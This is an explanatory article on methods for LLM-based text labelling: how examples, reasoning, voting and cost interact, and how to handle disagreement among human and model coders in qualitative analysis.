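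Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. Examples that show only answers may instead encourage a quick reply. In a separate test, o1-preview reasoned less and tended to score lower when the prompt stressed speed.

They also compared cost and accuracy on the whole of MedQA. GPT-4o reached about 88% for $5 with examples and 92% for $50 with Medprompt, while o1-preview reached 96% for $500 with five votes. o1-preview scored about as well in a single run, so most of its four-point gain over GPT-4o with Medprompt came from the stronger model rather than the vote.

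### When reasoning gets between the examples and the answer

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found that reasoning can make examples less useful. They tested 16 models on nine datasets where the model has to work out a rule from examples. In one task, the examples include

```
[81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] → [41, 0, 89]
[43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] → [22]
```

and the rule is to keep everything after the first zero. Direct answers beat chain of thought by 5.1 points on average, roughly 30% against 25%. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap widened as they went from 3 to 15.

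One suspected cause was distance, because a chain of thought puts perhaps 150 to 500 tokens between the examples and the answer. To test distance alone, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. They also took the reasoning a model had written, removed its conclusion, and put the rest before the examples, so that the answer again came soon after them. This recovered much of the loss, but direct answers were still better.

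On two datasets, models did better after filler than after real reasoning, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The reasoning itself was often wrong. On a dataset of invented words, models both stated and applied the rule correctly only 5.3% of the time, yet their answers with chain of thought were right 16.7% of the time. In the list task, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a program for the wrong rule and then gave the correct list, which its program would not have produced. The examples seem to have guided the answer directly, despite the reasoning.

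Models trained to reason at length had the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three of the datasets, and its base model, DeepSeek-V3, averaged 26.5% with direct answers. R1 used about 13 times as many tokens.

These puzzles have exact rules, and none involves labelling ordinary text. But something similar could happen with the shop's two demonstrations, in which a happy customer with a delivery complaint counts as "positive". A model that answers directly may follow that pattern, while one that reasons may list a good point and a bad one and conclude "mixed". If so, the shop could state its rule in the instruction, where the model is more likely to take it into account when reasoning.

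### Examples that include reasoning

The examples in *The Curse of CoT* contained no reasoning, unlike those in Medprompt. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples with worked reasoning still help newer models with mathematics. For strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 ones, most of the apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers corrected a scoring problem. The prompt told models to put their answer in a box, but a common scoring script took the last number in each output as the answer. Without examples, models often wrote more text after the box, so the script could pick up the wrong number. The researchers scored the number in the box instead.

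The examples had mainly helped by showing the models the output format, as they may have done for DeepSeek-R1 in the earlier sentiment study. Under the original scoring, the examples still gave part of their benefit when Cheng and colleagues replaced each question and its working with "xxx" and kept only the phrase "So the answer is". Older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained from real examples under the corrected scoring.

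Prompts with similar accuracy can still fail on different questions. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 school mathematics questions wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these questions were the same. A vote that mixes the two kinds of prompt might therefore correct more errors than a vote over one kind, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

Worked examples can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave such models long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to similar problems. One solution lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On graduate-level science questions, three solutions lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The models sometimes copied steps from a problem that looked similar but needed a different method. Removing the examples after the model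 had reasoned but before it wrote its answer recovered some of the lost accuracy.

The model did better when it compared the two problems, wrote down which methods carry over, and then solved the new problem without seeing the old solution. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the competition problems from 34% to 48%. However, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that examples improve reasoning models and reduce overthinking. So examples don't always do harm, and the kind of example probably matters.

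### Reasoning on and off with 0, 1 and 4 examples

*SyntaxBench* comes closest to directly measuring how examples, reasoning and votes interact, because it ran the same model with every combination of them. The model, Qwen3.6 27B, decided whether each of 800 strings, half of them palindromes, read the same in both directions.

| Examples | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Effect of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
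| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |

Reasoning and examples each improved accuracy when used alone, but using both gave lower accuracy than using either one. Four examples raised accuracy by 3.3 points with reasoning off and lowered it by 6.9 points with reasoning on, an interaction of −10.2 points. Testing each technique separately would not have revealed this. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from real palindromes. With four examples, the model missed 37 of the 400 palindromes with reasoning off and 91 with reasoning on.

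The examples gave answers without reasoning, so they may have shortened the model's reasoning, as may have happened with o1-preview. Comparing the length of the reasoning with and without examples would be a simple test of this.

The other models in the study are less informative. Gemma 4 31B improved with examples on most tasks when its reasoning was supposedly on. But with four examples, its scores on four of the six tasks were identical to the decimal with reasoning on and off, so the switch may have changed very little. DeepSeek-R1's "non-thinking" run did not really turn its reasoning off. That leaves one clear comparison between reasoning on and off, on a task about letters. Guo and colleagues used ordinary text but no examples, so their results can't show whether the same thing happens with ordinary text.

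Examples can still help current models that answer without reasoning. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1 Terra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", had to complete patterns of fruit words that followed a hidden map. It scored above 80% with 32 examples. The instruction did not reveal the pattern, so the model had to infer it from the sequences and examples in the prompt.

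### The best prompt for one run may not be the best for a vote

*Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared eight prompting strategies under majority voting, using six models and six benchmarks. Complicated prompts often did better with few samples, but simple chain of thought overtook them as the number of samples grew.

A prompt that is less accurate in a single run can be more accurate with voting. Suppose that, with two labels, prompt A always gets the same 70 of 100 messages right and the other 30 wrong, while prompt B has a 60% chance of being right on each message, independently in each run. With one run, A is more accurate, at 70% to 60%. With a majority vote over seven runs, B reaches 71.0%, while A stays at 70% because its answers never change. Real prompts differ less neatly, but anyone who plans to use voting should compare prompts on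 their voted answers as well as on single runs.

### An order for testing

Published results on the value of examples vary, so they are a poor substitute for testing on one's own texts. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), examples raised macro-F1 by 0.18 for two open models that sorted German survey answers by topic. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), Llama models labelled sentences as for, against or no argument, and mostly did no better with three examples than with none.

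With a few hundred labelled messages, a sensible order is:

1. Set some messages aside and don't look at them until the end.
2. Try a direct answer with a clear instruction. Read the errors, and fix any problems with the format before adding anything else.
3. Add examples, and compare a fixed set with similar ones chosen for each message.
4. Turn reasoning on, both with and without the examples. This completes the four combinations needed to calculate the interaction.
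5. Try voting on the best two prompts, with the labels in a different order in each run.

If a model always reasons, step 2 uses its lowest reasoning effort. The remaining tests cover only examples, the amount of reasoning and votes.

Each comparison should take cost into account. In the prices that Nori and colleagues list for GPT-4o and o1-preview, an output token costs four times as much as an input token. The cost of labelling one message with $m$ runs, in units of one input token, is then

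$$C = m\,(T_{\text{in}} + 4\,T_{\text{out}})$$

Suppose the instruction and message take 100 tokens, each example 30, the reasoning 200 and the label 2.

| Prompt | Runs | Cost per message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 1 | 108 |
| Direct answer, 10 examples | 1 | 408 |
| Reasoning | 1 | 908 |
| Reasoning, 10 examples | 1 | 1,208 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 4,540 |
| Reasoning, 10 examples | 5 | 6,040 |

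One reasoned answer costs the shop as much as a direct answer with 26 examples, and five reasoned votes cost as much as a direct answer with 147. Comparing options at equal cost is fair, and it favours examples even more if the provider charges less for text that every prompt shares. But more examples are not always better value. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) found that GPT-4o mini averaged 76.9% over six datasets with 300 fixed examples in every prompt, and 78.3% with only the five of 300 most similar to the input.

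Detecting small differences requires large samples. Krazius and colleagues used 200 test items per dataset and found no significant difference between the best setting and the runner-up. The two settings were often nearly tied, so this result doesn't show that examples are useless. On logical fallacies, the five similar examples scored 85.5% against 78.0% for no examples, but they did not test this difference for significance.

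They used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that exactly one of two prompts gets right. If there are 30 such items in 200 messages, a split of 18 to 12 could easily be chance ($p = 0.36$). The split would have to be at least 21 to 9, a six-point gap in accuracy, to pass the usual 5% threshold. A shop that finds a two-point gap should probably choose the cheaper prompt.

Trying many prompts on the same messages also favours whichever one happens to suit them, which is why some messages should be set aside. Nori and colleagues held back 20% of each dataset while they designed Medprompt, which then averaged 91.3% on the unseen questions and 90.6% on the rest. If the shop's chosen prompt scores much lower on its unseen messages, that lower score is the more reliable one.

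## Tasks in which careful readers disagree

The tests described so far compare a model's labels with correct ones. Some texts have no single correct label, because competent readers can defend different answers. Researchers who study interviews often face this problem and are divided on whether readers should aim for agreement.

### From interviews to codes and themes

In qualitative coding, a researcher attaches short labels, called codes, to passages of an interview or other text. If a codebook lists the codes and their definitions in advance, this is a classification task, except that one passage can take several codes or none. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. At least two trained people code the same passages independently, measure how well they agree and discuss the differences.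 A third person often decides the cases they can't settle.

Coders often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 passages is about money. They both answer yes for 12 and no for 80, and each answers yes alone for 4. They agree on 92%, but since each answers no 84% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 73% by chance. Kappa is therefore 0.70. By a common convention, 0.61 or more counts as substantial agreement.

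After coding, thematic analysis groups the codes into themes, which are broader patterns of meaning. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to analyze interviews with software engineers. One engineer said of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4 coded this passage as "recognition of false empathy" and grouped that code with others about bad managers under the theme "Learning by Contrast with Negative Models", meaning that engineers learn from such people what not to do. The researchers reviewed the codes before GPT-4 built themes from them, and then reviewed the themes.

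In thematic analysis, one researcher could reasonably put a passage in a theme about trust while another puts it in a different theme. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, point out that no set of themes is correct independently of the research question and the analyst's perspective. Their model produced fewer and broader themes than human analysts did.

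### Three sources of disagreement

Two readers may label a text differently because one made a mistake, the codebook is vague, or the text supports two interpretations.

A reader who skims the blender message and misses the late delivery would probably correct the mistake on a second look. Two careful readers may still disagree if the codebook doesn't specify whether delivery counts, which the shop can fix by adding a rule. But if the rule is to label how the customer feels overall, "mixed" and "negative" are both defensible, because readers can't tell from the message how much the customer minded the three weeks. Rewording the rule can't supply that information.

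Codebooks built on theory often have vague boundaries between categories. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 students labelled sentences from TED talks as expressing emotion, judging people's behaviour or evaluating things. A phrase like "a brave experiment" could praise either the experiment or the people who ran it. The students could also label a sentence "Ambiguous" if it fit more than one category, or "Uncertain". They did not agree well with each other, and models matched a trained linguist, whose labels were the standard for the test, better than the students did. Because one person set that standard, the models may only have come closer to that person's way of drawing the boundaries.

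We can't tell from the labels alone why two readers disagreed, but we can ask them to label the texts again after a break, and once more with a clearer codebook. Disagreements that remain after both steps probably come from the texts rather than from slips or an unclear codebook. A label that changes on rereading isn't always a slip, though, because a careful reader can change their mind. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the myths in much the same places each time but labeled the segments differently. With only one expert, we can't tell how common this is.

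*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives a more formal account. It writes reader $i$'s view of text $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the part that readers share and $\delta_{ij}$ is this reader's own interpretation. The label that the reader gives also depends on the difficulty of the text, the reader's stable habits and momentary noise. Running a model again is like asking one reader again. It averages out the momentary noise, but the model's own interpretation and habits stay the same however many times it runs.

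### What a vote assumes

Suppose six of ten careful readers label the blender message "mixed" and four label it "negative", while ten runs of a model all return "mixed". The majority vote of the runs matches the majority of readers, so an ordinary accuracy test would count it as correct. But someone who sees only the runs will think the message is clear. If each run gave the label of a reader picked at random from this group, all ten runs would return "mixed" only 0.6% of the time ($0.6^{10}$).

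The hidden disagreement among readers matters more when the shop counts labels. If it receives 100 messages that four in ten readers would call negative, the average reader will mark 40 of them as negative, but a majority vote on each message will mark none.

Voting relies on there being one right answer and on errors scattering, so that the right answer gets the most votes. Both assumptions are reasonable when the model only makes occasional slips. When the codebook is vague, the shop may have a right answer in mind, but every run can settle on the same wrong rule, so the errors may not scatter. When the text supports two readings, there is no single right answer, so the votes for "negative" aren't errors.

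### Groups of model coders

Borchers and colleagues tested whether models code text better when they imitate a team of human coders. Two copies of a model coded each passage, discussed their differences and tried to agree. If they kept disagreeing, a third copy decided. The copies had neutral, assertive or empathetic personas. The researchers tested six pairings of personas at three temperatures, for 18 configurations, on six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models applied eight codes, such as "Greetings" and "Guiding Feedback", to 579 passages from online mathematics tutoring.

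The analysis covered 77,273 decisions about whether a code applied to a passage. The table shows how often the models' decisions matched those of the human coders.

| Model | Single coder | Group consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 14B | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| WizardLM 2 7B | 87.2% | 85.6% |
| OpenHermes V2 7B | 85.8% | 84.9% |
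| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 81.6% |

The researchers also made 432 narrower comparisons, by model, code, persona and temperature. Of the 70 significant differences, 65 favoured the single coder. The other five came from OpenHermes on "Guiding Feedback".

These percentages measure the quality of the coding less well than they seem to. The human coders rarely used most of the codes, and their published rates average 7.6% per code. If those rates hold for the whole dataset, a program that assigned no codes would match the humans on about 92% of decisions, more than any model in the table. A group could therefore score lower just by assigning codes more readily.

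The discussions also contained little real argument. Borchers and colleagues read 900 turns from the cases where discussion had helped OpenHermes, and found a rationale in only about 80. The study is good evidence that this kind of discussion isn't worth running with small models, but it doesn't test a plain vote over independent runs.

When models debate a label, reaching agreement may not be a good sign. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two model coders debate their conflicting labels on four datasets from education, law, sociology and medicine. Intense debates that ended without agreement were associated with higher accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that making models argue would improve their labels, but it is a reason to look at unresolved cases before forcing a decision.

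### Blind review by an expert

A model's agreement with human coders is a poor measure of quality if the humans can be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. Three trained people and five models coded the messages with a 72-item codebook. An education researcher who had not done any of the coding then compared pairs of code sets for the same message without knowing who or what had produced them.

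Agreement between two sets of codes was measured in the same way as the word overlap described earlier. If one coder assigns "Grading" and another assigns "Grading" and "Unit Planning", the overlap is 0.5. The average was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so the models were clearly worse by the usual standard.

The expert's choices don't support that conclusion. The expert had a preference in 515 comparisons between a person's codes and a model's, choosing the person's 265 times and the model's 250 times. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37.3%, so the choice of model mattered more than whether a person or a model did the coding.

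An expert who chose at random would also have produced a nearly even result. The large gap between Opus and Haiku makes random choice unlikely, but some of the choices may still have been close to arbitrary. Showing the expert some of the pairs twice would have revealed how many.

The results for individual codes show how people can agree on a questionable convention. Human coders agreed fairly well on "ELA Skills Development", which covers reading and writing skills. But when only a model or only a person had assigned that code, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the human ones. The pattern reversed for "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to students' levels, with the expert endorsing 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'.

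Liu and colleagues conclude that the human coders shared a bias towards using some codes too narrowly. That is possible, but the expert is one more reader, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the coders. The figures for single codes are also based on few cases, with a median of 18. The study shows that an expert's judgement can differ from the coders' consensus, but it doesn't establish which is right.

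More runs would not have closed the gap between people and models, because the models largely repeated their answers. When Liu and colleagues ran four of the models again, kappa between the two runs was 0.87 to 0.995. Agreement across models was more informative. When all five models assigned a code, the human coders also assigned it 63% of the time, compared with 12% when only one model did. But 32% of the codes that people used were not assigned by any model, so a vote among the models could not have recovered them.

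### Themes that recur across runs

Themes must be grouped by meaning before a vote, because their wording rarely matches between runs. Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, ran three models six times each on an interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment. Software grouped themes whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.70, then kept the groups that appeared in at least half the runs. This left six themes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, five for GPT-4o and four for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

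The reported kappas were 0.907, 0.853 and 0.842, which would normally mean almost perfect agreement. The theme counts for Gemini don't fit such high agreement. Two of its themes appeared in five of six runs, and the other four in only three or four. If a theme appears in five of six runs, two runs agree about its presence in 10 of the 15 possible pairs, or 67%. No theme that appears in only some of the runs can have higher agreement, and kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement. The kappa of 0.907 must therefore measure something other than whether whole themes recur, or be based on a looser way of matching themes than the theme counts are.

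Even with a sound measure, recurrence shows only that a model tends to produce a theme. "Creative Liberation" was a consensus theme for GPT-4o and Claude but not for Gemini, so a researcher who had used only Gemini might never have considered it. The rule also drops any theme that appears in just two of six runs. This protects against themes the model invented, but it would also drop an unusual, well-supported interpretation. Jain and colleagues leave the threshold adjustable and recommend that researchers review the less frequent themes themselves.

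### Predicting how readers will split

A model could instead estimate the share of readers who would choose each label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. Several people had labelled each text, so the share $p$ who chose a label was known. The paper measured a model's error as the distance between its estimate $\hat{p}$ and $p$. It also measured whether the model predicted more disagreement on texts where people disagreed more. It calculated disagreement as the variance $p(1-p)$, which is highest when readers split evenly.

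The estimates came either from asking the model directly what share of people would choose the label, or from asking it ten times for the most likely human label and counting the answers. If six of ten readers chose "mixed" for the blender message, a direct answer of "60%" has no error, while ten answers of "mixed" give an estimate of 100%, which is 40 points too high.

On texts where readers strongly disagreed, asking the model what share of readers would choose each label gave a more accurate estimate of the split than counting its sampled answers in 98% of comparisons. Counting sampled answers was usually better at predicting the majority label. When readers are split six to four, a model predicting the majority label should still give that label every time, so the same prompt can't also estimate the split well.

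Ni and colleagues tested 60 combinations of reasoning, model size, examples and way of estimating. They compared models trained to reason, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with ordinary models built on the same bases. The table gives the average error in percentage points when the models stated a share for strongly disputed texts. (The averages are calculated from the published results for each dataset.)

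| Model and prompt | No examples | Five examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, direct answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary model, chain of thought | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Model trained to reason | 24.6 | 26.4 |

A chain of thought helped ordinary models, mostly when the prompt had no examples. Models trained to reason did worse than ordinary models with a chain of thought, and longer reasoning rarely helped them. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases and found that the reasoning models usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models took people's different backgrounds into account. They suggest the cause may be training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one answer.

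None of these averages is good. The researchers chose the disputed texts so that between a third and a half of readers held the minority view, which means that answering "50%" every time would have been wrong by at most 17 points. Using that fixed answer requires knowing which texts are disputed, and the models were not good at identifying them. On a random selection of texts, with a chain of thought and no examples, the correlation between predicted and actual variance averaged 0.12 to 0.36, depending on the dataset. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human labels generally did better, so a model's estimate is a weak substitute for asking several people.

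### Separating ambiguity from model error

When a model's labels differ from the reference labels, it is useful to know how much a better prompt could fix. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose having two new human annotators label a small sample, using the same instructions as the model. If the annotators make the same kind of error as the model, Xu and colleagues attribute part of the model's error to the task.

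The method is for ordered labels, such as grades. An error of one step is a boundary error, and an error of two or more is a conceptual one. With "negative", "mixed" and "positive", confusing "mixed" with "negative" is a boundary error. For each kind, the part of the model's error that comes from the task is

$$T = \frac{H}{H + M} \times M$$

where $H$ is the human error rate and $M$ is the model's.

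Xu and colleagues used this on four education tasks, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 made fewer errors on every task, but the estimated task error changed by less than one percentage point. It also stayed nearly the same across prompting methods, including examples, chain of thought and a vote over five outputs. They conclude that better models and prompts remove the model's own errors but not the task's ambiguity.

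The formula produces much of this stability by itself. Suppose people make errors on 10% of texts and an old model on 30%. The task error is then 0.10 / 0.40 × 30% = 7.5%. If a new model makes errors on 20%, the task error is 6.7%. The model's error rate has fallen by ten points and the task error by less than one, whatever the remaining errors are like. The formula also doesn't account for whether people and the model made errors on the same texts. A more direct test would compare the model's error rates on texts where readers agree and texts where they disagree.

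Distinguishing boundary errors from conceptual ones is still useful. In one task, annotators rated how far a teacher's reply builds on a student's remark. Most human errors there were boundary errors, and tuning the prompt with 200 labelled examples substantially improved the model's accuracy. In another task, which classified tutors' moves, human errors were mostly conceptual and better prompts helped little. Some of what the method counts as ambiguity in the task is therefore probably a vague boundary that examples can clarify, though the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from four tasks and two annotators.

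### Should coders aim to agree?

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed what is now called reflexive thematic analysis, argue in *One size fits all?* that agreement between coders is the wrong standard for it. The researcher has no fixed codebook and develops codes while reading, then builds themes from them. Braun and Clarke regard the researcher's own perspective as a resource, because meaning depends on context and on who is reading. If two people produced identical codes, that would show they had learned to read alike, which is not the aim. Good work doesn't require a team, and a team may not even be desirable.

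They also distinguish a theme from a topic. "Barriers to talking about stress" is a topic, under which people may have said different things. "Weight-loss activity as good for every woman" is a theme, because it states an idea that the passages share. Coders agree more easily on topics, so a researcher who pursues high agreement may end up with a list of subjects and little interpretation. The same could happen to a researcher who keeps only the themes that recur across a model's runs.

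The case for measuring reliability is strongest when the codes will be counted. Suppose the shop reports that complaints about delivery rose from 9% of messages in May to 12% in June. If one person coded May and another coded June, and the second reads "it took three weeks" as a complaint more readily, the increase may be due to the change of coder. Having both people code the same sample and calculating kappa would reveal the disagreement. A fixed codebook also lets other people repeat the work and dispute particular decisions. Braun and Clarke accept that reliability measures belong in some forms of thematic analysis, but object to reviewers who demand them for every form.

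These positions conflict less than they seem to, because counting and interpretation have different requirements. Coders producing a count have to apply the same rule. An interpretation has to be argued from the text so that other readers can assess it, and a second reader who disagrees may improve it.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should take part in reflexive work at all. The open letter *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) argued on behalf of 419 researchers that such analysis requires a human with a position of their own. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) replied that complete rejection could stop methods from developing. Greenhalgh's *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* distinguishes analysis led by AI from practices led by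 people. On that view, it would matter whether a researcher lets repeated runs choose the themes or uses them to find passages worth rereading.

### Keeping the minority reading

The simplest remedy is to report how readers' votes split. For the blender message, the shop can record six votes for "mixed" and four for "negative", along with a reason for each. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which researchers argue that reducing repeated judgements to a majority label can discard meaningful information, and train models on the distribution of labels instead.

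The votes have to come from people, at least for a random sample of texts. Three readers per text are rather few, because if readers in general split 60 to 40 on a message, all three will agree 28% of the time and the message will look clear. With five readers, this falls to 9%. Even with ten readers, if six choose "mixed", the share among all readers could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%, so the exact split on a single message means little. The average over many messages is much more reliable.

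Running a model several times with varied prompts can help identify which other texts people should read. This method misses some disputed texts, such as the blender message, for which ten runs gave the same answer. A model's stated confidence may also help, but its usefulness varies by model. In the study of teachers' messages, Claude Opus 4.8's agreement with human coders rose from 17% at its lowest confidence to 83% at its highest. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreement hardly changed between confidence levels of 0.5 and 0.9. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) also reports an overconfident run whose confidence could not be used to identify the problem items.

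People who decide the difficult cases should not see the model's answer first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotes from community conversations, some of them with suggestions from a model. The main experiment used quotes from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. With GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase.

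The suggestions also raised the number of quotes labelled "Basing decisions on data" from 4 to 19, which could lead a health department to overestimate how much people relied on data. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the assisted labels, although its own labels had not changed. The suggestions did not save time. The annotators were crowd workers, and experts might be harder to sway.

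*WhoSaidIt* (2026) used a safer arrangement, in which the people relabelling texts could not see Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output at first. Many of the texts were picked because the model disagreed with their existing labels. Texts chosen this way are harder than average, so the shop would still need a random sample to estimate how often readers disagree overall.

When the shop has to choose one action, the majority label may not be the best guide. Suppose it is deciding whether to apologise for the late blender, and treats the readers' split as a 40% chance that the customer is unhappy. Apologising is then worthwhile if ignoring an unhappy customer does more than one and a half times as much harm as an unnecessary apology. The shop can make that calculation only if it has kept the four votes for "negative".
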